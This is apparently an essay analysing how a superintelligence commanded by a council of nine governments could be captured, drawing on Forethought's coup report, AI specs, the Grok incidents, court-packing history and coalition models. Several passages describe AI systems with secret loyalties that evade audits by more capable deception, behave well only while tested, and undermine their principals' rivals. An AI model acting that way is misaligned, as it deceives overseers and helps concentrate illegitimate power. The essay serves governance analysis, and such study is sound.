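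Under this rule, factions would fight in courts and legislatures, as they long have. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Its co-author Tom Davidson told the podcast host Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less safe from elected leaders who fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to gather power. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely seen as authoritarian by 2020. A law-following servant would have refused the illegal steps in that change but carried out the rest.

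It is often difficult to tell a lawful transfer of power from a seizure. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and storm troopers stood in the hall during the vote. A servant would have had to either accept the vote as lawful and obey Hitler from then on, or reject it and overrule a parliament.

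The law also has gaps. Davidson thinks current American law might allow military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's examples, a government in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders from the head of state. The gaps would be wider for a servant of nine governments. No legislature makes law for all nine, and the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority.

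Courts need months to settle a constitutional crisis, while a superintelligence could act in minutes. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that military AIs could follow their best reading of the law in the meantime, or stay out of the crisis and leave it to human soldiers. But staying out can help people who are plotting to seize power. Davidson told Filan that if 10% of the AIs secretly served the plotters and the other 90% did nothing, the 10% would be enough for the plot to succeed. So staying out is a safe default only while human forces can still stop the AIs that do act.

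### A servant that judges for itself

No list of laws and offices covers every crisis, so the council might ask the servant to decide whether an order is legitimate. The servant would then in effect be a tenth member with a veto. It would have no family to threaten and little use for money, and it would know more law and history than any judge.

A faction would then have to persuade the superintelligence. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that convince military AIs to support a coup. They could also control what the AIs see, for instance by staging an emergency. A superintelligence would be hard to fool for long, so it would usually be easier to control the people who train it and write its specification. A faction that controlled them could decide in advance what the superintelligence regards as legitimate, and would not need to persuade it later.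 Factions would therefore compete for control of the engineers, whoever approves their work, and whoever appoints them.

This protection would reduce the commanders' control. A servant able to refuse a dictator could also refuse a lawful government by mistake, and the more firmly it held to its judgement, the harder it would be to correct. The assumption of obedience is also weaker, because the nine members are no longer fully in command if the servant's view of legitimacy can override all of them.

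### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Current developers mix several of these rules. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's specification for its AI, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that Anthropic's instructions come first, then those of operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and then those of users.

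Claude's highest priority is what Anthropic calls safety, meaning not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude. According to Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, this includes not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut Claude down or train a new model. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but speaks only for himself.

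Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, calls this kind of refusal conscientious objection. He worries that the constitution works well enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules.

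The January 2026 text of *Claude’s Constitution* suggests that Claude judge legitimacy by asking whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic rules out any help with the most extreme seizures of power, whatever the argument for them. If Claude has strong evidence that its chain of command is compromised, because someone has stolen it or someone at Anthropic is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining.

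These clauses would hinder an executive who needed Claude's help to take power. They offer much less protection against one who controlled its training, since Claude would not resist retraining and the next version might not object. Anthropic accepts this weakness because an AI that fought off retraining whenever it distrusted its trainers could not be corrected if its own judgement were bad.

OpenAI relies more on rank. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. It also told the models not to take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality, for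 example by whistleblowing. Under that version, a model could refuse to help with a coup but was not supposed to report it to the police.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced that version with one built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new section covers human oversight. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

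Both companies put themselves at the top of the chain of command, so it matters who speaks for the company. In the January text, Anthropic gives the final say on safety to its official decision-making processes rather than to any individual. But a faction that took over those processes would gain that authority. An article in Lawfare objects that calling Anthropic's document a "constitution" gives it the authority of public law, although it governs a company's product and leaves the company with ultimate authority.

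A company can also rewrite its specification. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that the United States Constitution gets some of its power from being hard to amend, but he thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its own document that way, because the company will need to correct it. He is probably right about the present. For a shared superintelligence, the same flexibility would be dangerous, because a faction among those who can easily correct the text could also easily turn it to its own purposes.

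A faction that won the fight over the text would still have to make the AI follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its main, general-access models. Some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, and a servant shared by nine heads of government would be highly specialised too.

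### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed insiders for changes to its chatbot, Grok. Like most chatbots, Grok follows standing instructions that its developer adds to every conversation and can edit within minutes.

In February 2025 users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change broke company policy and got past its review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's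 instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Another incident, in July, involved no unauthorised change. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested question, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI explained that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and so looked up the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions. On xAI's account, Grok had inferred whose views to follow without being told to treat Musk's as authoritative, which suggests that vague instructions can leave an AI to supply its own recognition rule.

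These incidents show that one person inside a company could get past its review process and change how an AI behaved towards the public, although they concerned a chatbot's opinions and gave nobody command of anything. The changes were discovered quickly because Grok answers huge numbers of people in public and some of them noticed. A superintelligence that worked in private for nine people would have far fewer users who could notice such a change.

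### Getting round the rule

Forethought groups the dangers into three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. With singular loyalty, an institution's AIs openly obey one leader. A leader who replaced his soldiers and officials with such AIs would no longer need anyone's consent. Forethought does not expect this by default, because there would also be pressure to make AIs follow the law and ethical norms. But leaders already have authority, and in a war or other emergency they could demand obedient systems at short notice.

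A secret loyalty would make a council's official recognition rule meaningless while leaving it in place. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiaries, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also be behind it. In April 2025 it judged that nobody could easily hide such a loyalty in a prominent AI, because the work took many people and the deception was still crude. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AIs took over AI research. Detection methods would improve too, but the company with the most capable AI might be the only one able to check that AI properly.

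With exclusive access, one person or a small group gets much better AI than everyone else, or much more of it, and uses it to outmaneuver them. The AI doesn't have to be disloyal. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, if each copy used no more computing power than a human brain. A council member who controlled how the servant's time was divided could give most of it to his own projects. His colleagues would still have equal votes, but they would be competing with someone who had far more and far better advice.

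Open obedience to one person, secret loyalty, and exclusive access each make the others easier to achieve. AIs that openly obey one executive can follow his order to make later AIs secretly loyal to him. Exclusive access to the best AI helps him plan this and leaves his colleagues with weaker tools for detecting it. A secretly loyal AI can then give him its full help and everyone else less, which widens his advantage further.

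Suppose, with invented figures, that a council has three safeguards, one against each danger, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. But if the first failure raises the second safeguard's chance of failing to 50%, and the third also has a 50% chance of failing once the first two have, all three fail in 2.5% of cases, or 25 times as often. A council should therefore not treat safeguards as independent merely because they deal with different problems.

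Forethought illustrates the combination with the fictional Nathan Reeves, who runs a single American superintelligence project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AIs that answer only to him. When he starts to fear what the Pentagon will do with his work, an AI adviser that nobody else can consult suggests making all future systems loyal to him. The armed forces deploy these systems, and when the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. Reeves needs no foreign backing or army of his own, because the state itself has deployed robots that obey him.

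All of this depends on AIs much more capable than those of 2025, when Forethought was writing. Singular and secret loyalties also become dangerous mainly after governments and armies come to rely on AIs. Forethought says the risk is highest if one project is far ahead, because otherwise people with equally good AI could keep each other in check.

### A committee that votes after the struggle is over

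The AI Futures Project's story about a company chief executive shows what a council might look like after a successful secret capture. In the summer of 2027, he sees that the government is starting to grasp the importance of superintelligence and will soon want control of his company. He wants to cure cancer and bring about a grand future, and he likes being in charge. Like a rival who expects to weaken, he decides to act early by giving the company's AIs a secret loyalty to himself before he has worked out whether to use it.

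The President's new committee then takes over the company's decisions and ends the chief executive's special access to the AIs. He appears to have lost much of his power, but the AIs already serve him. The government shuts down the rival American projects and hands over their computing power, and their leaders join what they believe is a shared effort.

Those leaders are suspicious and insist that their own AIs examine his for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, but the tests find nothing because his AI is far more capable than the ones examining it. The rivals are still not convinced. They also envy the chief executive, so the government and the committee attribute their complaints to envy, and nobody wants to stop using the best AI during a race with China.

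The AI advises everyone, but it gives him better advice and sometimes undermines his rivals at important moments, so he never needs to stage a coup. A friendly president takes office and makes him a special adviser, and over time he replaces the other advisers with loyalists. The story compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne. Foreign diplomats settle matters with him, then hold a ceremony with the president.

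A secret capture of this kind would be worse for the other members than an open one. If five of the nine members removed the other four from the recognition rule, the four would know at once and could appeal to courts, voters or an army. Because the capture in the story is secret, the members keep bargaining for votes on a committee that no longer decides anything. A council in that position could avoid a violent struggle, and an observer might take the lack of violence as proof that sharing command had worked.

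The story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, that other people cannot reliably check which goals those are, that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is power-hungry enough to use the chance. The AI Futures Project admits some tension between the first two assumptions, since developers who cannot tell what goals an AI has would find it hard to give it the right ones. The chief executive cannot inspect his AI either, so he has to take its loyalty on trust, a risk that a cautious person might not take.

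The team's guesses of 2% to 20% assume that AI does not take over by itself, so someone who thought such a takeover as likely as not would halve them to between 1% and 10%. The team expects the danger to be lower if alignment proves so difficult that the government has to slow development down and watch the companies closely. It also thinks that stopping insiders from making AIs personally loyal to them would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing harmful goals of their own. It thinks a government that took the problem seriously could stop the insiders, though in the story the oversight begins a few months too late.

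## Packing councils and rewriting the rules

A faction with enough votes can openly bring in new members until it controls the rules as well as the daily orders, whereas the chief executive in that story has to tamper with his AIs in secret.

### How five votes become eight

Suppose ordinary orders still need only five of the council's nine votes, but changing the recognition rule takes two thirds, or six. A faction of five can command the servant but cannot remove the other four members. If five votes are also enough to create and fill a seat, the faction can add three supporters and hold 8 of 12 seats, exactly two thirds. It can then rewrite the recognition rule by the proper procedure, and a servant that follows procedure would have no grounds to refuse.

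A minority can do this too if it controls appointments, for instance because one of its members is a president with the right to name new members. On a council of nine, a faction of four that adds two supporters has 6 of 11 votes, a majority. If it adds six, it has 10 of 15, or two thirds. In general, a faction that holds *a* of *n* seats reaches two thirds by adding 2*n* − 3*a* supporters.

Replacing an opponent with a supporter takes the fewest moves, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

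| Starting position and goal | Supporters to add | Opponents to remove | Opponents to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine, to reach two thirds | 3 (8 of 12) | 2 (5 of 7) | 1 (6 of 9) |
| Four of nine, to reach a majority | 2 (6 of 11) | 2 (4 of 7) | 1 (5 of 9) |
| Four of nine, to reach two thirds | 6 (10 of 15) | 3 (4 of 6) | 2 (6 of 9) |

The larger majority is also safer from defectors. On a council of twelve, the four losers need seven votes, so they have to win over three of the eight members in the majority. Before the council was enlarged, they needed only one of the five.

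But expanding to eight members for safety cuts each of the five's equal share from 20% to 12.5%. The five would therefore rather appoint people who take orders than people who expect an equal share, but they would have to agree on whom the newcomers obey. If they let one of the five pick all three newcomers, he controls four of the faction's eight votes, as many as his original partners have together, and may be able to exclude them.

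Higher thresholds make packing slower. The five would have to add 7 supporters to reach three quarters and 11 to reach four fifths. Adding members cannot produce unanimity, so a faction could not use packing to get around the unanimity rule in *AI 2027*, though it could still expel whoever refused to sign. A high threshold for changing the rules protects little if a bare majority can add or expel members.

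A party can also win a two-thirds majority in an ordinary election and then make that majority easier to keep. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 53% of the vote in Hungary and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, just over the two thirds required to change the constitution. They passed a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and rewrote the electoral law. In 2014 their vote fell to 45%, but they still won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for two thirds. The new rules explain only part of that result, because the opposition was also divided.

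### Adding, removing and swapping judges

Many of the clearest examples come from courts, because they have few seats and the changes are public. Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, point out that adding judges is only one of several ways to pack a court. Their earlier paper in Czech, *Court-packing aneb jak obsadit soudy svými lidmi* (2019), sorts the techniques into three strategies: expanding a court, emptying it, and replacing its sitting judges.

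In 2004, supporters and opponents of President Hugo Chávez each held about half of the 20 seats on Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal. His allies in the National Assembly then passed a law that added 12 seats. It also let a simple majority of the Assembly choose judges after three failed attempts to reach two thirds, so the opposition could not block them. If Chávez kept ten votes and gained all 12 new ones, he would have 22 of 32, or 69%. By December other seats had also fallen vacant, and the Assembly filled 17 at once. In Argentina, President Menem gained only four new Supreme Court seats in 1990, but two of the original five judges resigned, so he appointed six of the nine.

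The US Congress used the emptying strategy in 1866, when it was at odds with President Andrew Johnson. It cut the Supreme Court from ten seats to seven, eliminating seats as justices died or retired, and Johnson never appointed anyone to the Court. Congress set the number at nine in 1869, after Ulysses Grant had replaced Johnson.

El Salvador's legislature replaced judges much faster. On 1 May 2021, the first day of its new term, 64 of the 84 deputies voted to dismiss all five judges of the constitutional chamber and installed five others the same night. In September the new judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although earlier judges had read the constitution as forbidding it. He won that term in 2024.

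Replacing members would be harder on a council of nine heads of government, since no faction could dismiss another country's president, but a faction could dispute who represents that country. In October 1971 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 76 to 35 that the government in Beijing represented China. The government in Taipei lost China's permanent seat on the Security Council, and the veto that came with it, to Beijing without any amendment to the UN Charter. Whoever checks the nine members' credentials could similarly change who sits on the council commanding a shared superintelligence.

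### When the threat is enough, and when packing fails

Britain's monarchs could once create as many members of the House of Lords as they liked. In December 1711 the Lords voted against the government's plan for peace with France. Within weeks Queen Anne packed the chamber with twelve new peers, which gave the government a majority and helped to end a war that had lasted about ten years.

Later governments mostly got their way by threatening to create new peers. In 1832 William IV agreed to create enough peers to pass the Reform Bill, and most of its opponents then stayed away and let it through. In 1911 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had a similar promise from George V and a list of about 250 possible peers. The Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up their power to veto most laws. Many of them preferred losing that power to sharing the chamber with hundreds of new opponents, who would have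 outvoted them anyway. A council minority that expected three new seats to be added might likewise accept a poor bargain.

President Franklin Roosevelt tried to pack the Supreme Court in 1937 and failed, even though he had just won re-election by a landslide. The Court had struck down several of his laws, some of them by five votes to four. He asked Congress for an extra justice for every one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. He already had four votes, so six reliable appointments would have given him 10 of 15. His party held more than three quarters of the Senate, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Many Democrats disliked the precedent, and few people believed his first explanation, that elderly judges had fallen behind with their work. He also needed new justices less by then, because since March the Court had upheld a minimum wage law and Social Security,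 and one of the justices who usually voted against him had retired.

In 2018 Poland's government lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. That would have removed 27 of the 72 judges and let the government's allies choose their successors. In October the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and by the end of the year parliament had reinstated the judges.

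Both Roosevelt and the Polish government needed the consent of people they did not control. Roosevelt depended on senators with their own voters, and Poland belonged to the European Union, whose court its government could not easily defy. A council that commanded a superintelligence might answer to no higher court. Packing could then be stopped only if some of the five members refused to vote for the new seats, perhaps because they could work out who would be excluded next.

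Fear of retaliation might also restrain them. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective* lists five considerations for judging whether a packing is legitimate: the state of the country's democracy, the stated purpose, the available alternatives, the process and the risk of repetition. Repeated packing would quickly enlarge the council. Once the five have enlarged it to 12, the other four hold a third of the seats. If those four later gain the power to appoint, they would have to add 12 seats to hold two thirds, making 24 in all. If power changed hands again, regaining two thirds would require enlarging the council to 48. But fear of retaliation restrains a faction only if its rivals could later gain power, and they could not if the first packing let the five remove them from the recognition rule.

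### How Stalin appointed his electors

Packing gives a faction its majority in one move, whereas Stalin built one that kept renewing itself. The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party elected him general secretary on 3 April 1922, with Molotov and Kuibyshev as his fellow secretaries, according to Archontology's *USSR*, a register of office-holders. The post seemed to be mostly paperwork, and few people outside the leadership took much notice of him. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Khrushchev telling delegates in 1956 that 99% of them had known very little about Stalin before 1924.

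The historian Robert Daniels called Stalin's method a circular flow of power. The general secretary's office assigned or recommended the party's provincial secretaries, who steered the local conferences that chose delegates to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the general secretary. Each body voted, but Stalin had helped to place the people who managed the votes. Between the congresses of 1922 and 1923 alone, his office made more than 10,000 assignments.

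The Central Committee also grew, from 27 full members in 1922 to 40 in 1923, 53 in 1924, 63 in 1925 and 71 in 1927. If all 27 original members had opposed Stalin and every new seat had gone to a supporter, he would have had 62% of the votes by 1927. Lenin himself had suggested adding 50 to 100 workers to the committee in December 1922, partly to keep the quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky from splitting the party. But the enlargement created dozens of seats for delegates whom Stalin's appointees had helped to select.

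At the congress of December 1925, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev attacked Stalin's leadership and lost by 559 votes to 65. The Leningrad delegation stood by Zinoviev, who ran the party there, so control of appointments helped Stalin's rival too, but only in one city. The Central Committee then enlarged the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, from seven full members to nine, demoting Kamenev and promoting three of Stalin's supporters. Counting Trotsky as an opponent, although he had not yet joined forces with the other two, Stalin's side went from four of seven to seven of nine. By the end of 1930, three of those seven, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, had lost their seats, and Stalin later had two of them shot.

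Stalin could also pack a single meeting. In 1927 the opposition wanted the party to print its programme before the next congress, as it had done under Lenin. The majority refused, citing the party's rules on timetables. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes how Stalin, who controlled the agenda, invited allies from another party body, the Central Control Commission, to help overwhelm Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev in the debate. A council can count votes carefully and still lose control over who attends and what it votes on.

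Some historians doubt that Stalin's office chose people mainly for their loyalty to him, because it handled too many cases to examine each one closely. On their account, provincial secretaries backed him because he protected them from local rivals and let them keep their posts. He would then have had a bargain with them more than control over them, and they could have withdrawn their support if the bargain stopped benefiting them.

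With a superintelligence's help, a council secretary could examine ten thousand candidates in an afternoon, including what each had written about him and whom each owed a favour. If the candidates he picked became the engineers, auditors and officials who choose or confirm the council, he would have rebuilt Stalin's loop, with better information than Stalin's clerks had. His colleagues could break it by giving appointments to someone else, or by letting every member use the superintelligence to examine the secretary's choices. They would have to do so early, while appointments still seemed like routine work.

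### Musk's suit against OpenAI

People already go to court over who controls the companies that are trying to build a superintelligence. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a new for-profit company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. At first almost the same people sat on both boards. A faction that wanted control of OpenAI therefore couldn't get it by buying shares, and would have to win over the Foundation's directors or find a court willing to remove them.

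Elon Musk tried to buy control of OpenAI in February 2025 by leading a $97.4 billion offer for its nonprofit's assets, but the board turned it down. He was already suing OpenAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity" and asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). After three weeks of testimony in spring 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder,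 *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

He lost because he missed a three-year deadline. A faction that takes control in small steps could benefit from such deadlines, since its rivals may not be sure what it is doing until it is too late to sue. With a superintelligence, the struggle might be over within three years. The case doesn't show whether the people in control of a superintelligence would step down if a judge told them to, because the court never ordered anybody to step down.

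### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, comes closer to a fight over command. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department's terms of use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

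On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

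Part of that accusation went back to a December meeting. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The company evidently saw this as flexibility, but to the department it looked like a private firm approving orders in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it, or see what the department asked it to do. The two limits existed only in a contract. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department could test before using it.

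On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The court considered future models as well as the one already in use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that they made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

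Neither ruling is final. The government's appeal in the California case was still before the Ninth Circuit in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

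The two courts applied different laws and also considered different kinds of control. Judge Lin asked what Anthropic could do to the copy of Claude that the department already had, while the D.C. Circuit's majority asked who would shape the next one. If a council held the running copy of a shared AI but left its training to one faction, the council would have command only until the next update. It could test the update first, as the department can with Claude. Testing is a reasonable safeguard against today's models, but it would be much weaker against a superintelligence with a secret loyalty, which might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The majority's concern would therefore become more serious as AI became more capable, whatever its merits in Anthropic's case. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody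 fully understands.

Both sides have so far fought with contracts, public statements and lawsuits. The stakes stayed manageable partly because each could do without the other. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth had several to choose from. Even so, the government found it hard to stay away from a better model. In April, less than two months after the ban, White House officials were discussing working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. If Claude had been the only superintelligence, Hegseth would have had no other supplier, so his threat to exclude Anthropic would have had little force and he would have been left with the threat to compel the company to hand Claude over.

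## Purges and how a ruling group shrinks

If five members of the council expel the other four, any three of the five can then expel two more. A member who might be one of those two has a reason to keep the first four on the council, so a faction with enough votes for a purge may still decide against one.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, presents a model based on this kind of foresight. Each person or bloc has a fixed amount of power, which could be votes, soldiers or money. A group with more than half of the power can expel everyone else for good. Those who stay share the prize in proportion to their power, so each wants the group to be as small as possible without losing their own place in it. Nobody can make a binding promise, and everybody can work out whom the survivors would expel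 next.

### Why a majority might expel nobody

If three blocs hold two, three and four of the nine seats, any two of them have a majority and could expel the third. But the larger of the two remaining blocs would then have a majority on its own and could expel the smaller. For example, if the blocs of two and three expelled the bloc of four, the bloc of three would hold three of the five remaining seats. The smaller bloc in each pair therefore refuses to join an expulsion, and all three blocs stay.

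This balance is fragile. If the largest bloc gains one seat from either of the others, it has five of nine and rules alone.

Great strength does not protect a bloc either. If a fourth bloc with eight seats enters alongside the original three, it is twice as strong as any other but one seat short of a majority of the 17. No other bloc can safely join it, because its eight seats outnumber any two of the others combined. The three smaller blocs have nine seats between them, so they expel it and then hold each other in check as before. Something similar happened in 1953 to Beria, the Soviet police chief, whose colleagues did not trust each other but feared him more.

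The council of nine, where each member has one vote, expels one member and then stops. The reason is easiest to see in smaller groups. Two members are safe from each other because neither has a majority. In a group of three, any two can expel the third and are then safe themselves. Four members are safe because an expulsion takes three votes, and the three who remained would soon expel one of their own. By the same reasoning, councils of five, six or seven shrink to four, while a council of eight stays at eight.

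Real allies are never exactly equal, and this changes which group sizes are stable. If one of two partners is even slightly stronger, he can get rid of the other. Three people are then safe, because if two expelled the third, the stronger of them would soon expel the other. A group of nine near-equals shrinks to seven. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Three-person juntas are common, but that may be because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force.

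Roman history fits the model only in part. Caesar and Pompey went to war about four years after Crassus, the third partner in their alliance, died. But when Octavian pushed out Lepidus in 36 BC, leaving only himself and Mark Antony, Antony did not stop him. Octavian defeated Antony five years later. Antony either failed to foresee this or could not prevent it.

The model also works only if members know who would be expelled next. If five of the nine expelled four, they would then expel one more to become four, but with equal votes nobody could say which of the five it would be. Each would have a four-in-five chance of getting a quarter of the prize. That is worth 20% on average, compared with 12.5% on a council of eight, so an ambitious member might take the risk. If the nine could all ask the same superintelligence who was likely to lose, that person might find out in time to refuse to join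 the purge.

Binding promises can make a purge easier. If the blocs of two and three seats could promise never to turn on each other, they could safely expel the bloc of four. A servant that enforced private pacts among its commanders would make such promises believable, and so would help a majority get rid of everyone else, unless all the members had already made a pact to protect one another.

A higher threshold can backfire in the same way. Suppose expulsion takes two thirds of the seats. The blocs of four and three hold seven of the nine seats, so together they can expel the bloc of two. The bloc of four then holds only 57% of the remaining seats, too few to expel the bloc of three. Under simple majority rule, the bloc of three would have refused to take part, because the bloc of four could have expelled it next.

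### Taking power a little at a time

In the coalition model, everyone's power stays fixed until somebody is expelled. A real ruler can gain power while every colleague keeps his seat, for instance by appointing a friendly general or taking over a budget. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modelled a dictator who does this while his allies decide whether to stage a coup. The threat of a coup still restrains the ruler in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship. If enough of the ruler's power grabs succeed, his allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup, and the dictatorship becomes an established one.

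A ruler's allies cannot see everything he does. In a simple example, they get 50% of the benefits of rule while power is shared, but would get 10% once they could no longer remove him. A coup today is worth 40% to them, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure. The ruler replaces the head of the palace guard, and the allies do not know whether the change is innocent or a power grab. Tolerating it is worth 50% if it is innocent and 10% if it is a power grab, so they should rebel only if they think a power grab is more than 25% likely. A ruler who keeps suspicion below that level can take several such steps, each of which makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

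Rulers have good reason to fear their colleagues. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) lists 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. These figures cover only rulers who fell, so they do not show how likely any particular plot was to succeed.

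Some rulers move much faster than this step-by-step account suggests. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators gain a lot of power quickly after a failed coup. The ruler learns who his enemies are and how weak they have become, and he has a reason to act. A council could face the same danger after it stopped a member from capturing the servant. The other eight would be frightened, and one of them might ask for emergency powers.

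### What happens when the ruler no longer needs allies

Dictators usually put up with dangerous colleagues because they need them. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, note that even Stalin relied on allies to administer the Soviet Union. A ruler who replaces able colleagues with obedient ones tends to govern worse. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, write that dictatorships commonly hire loyalists for jobs that require competence.

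In a model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he comes to value loyalty even more and competence even less. Nobody around him can then stop a disastrous decision. Egorov and Sonin's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward.

A ruler with sole command of an obedient superintelligence would escape this trade-off, because his best adviser would also be his most loyal one. He could dismiss every minister without the ministries running any worse. He would also have much less to fear from a coup if the superintelligence ran the barracks and the telephone network. In the earlier example, the allies could insist on a decent share because a coup was worth 40% to them. If a coup were worth almost nothing to them, the ruler might still share power out of affection or principle, but his allies could not force him to.

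The members lose this protection only if someone captures the servant. As long as an order takes five votes, even the most ambitious member needs four colleagues, because the servant will not obey him alone. The members' safety therefore depends more on the recognition rule than on their personal relations. A council could be stable for years, as the coalition model describes, and then lose that stability in an afternoon if someone captures the servant.

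### When rulers purge

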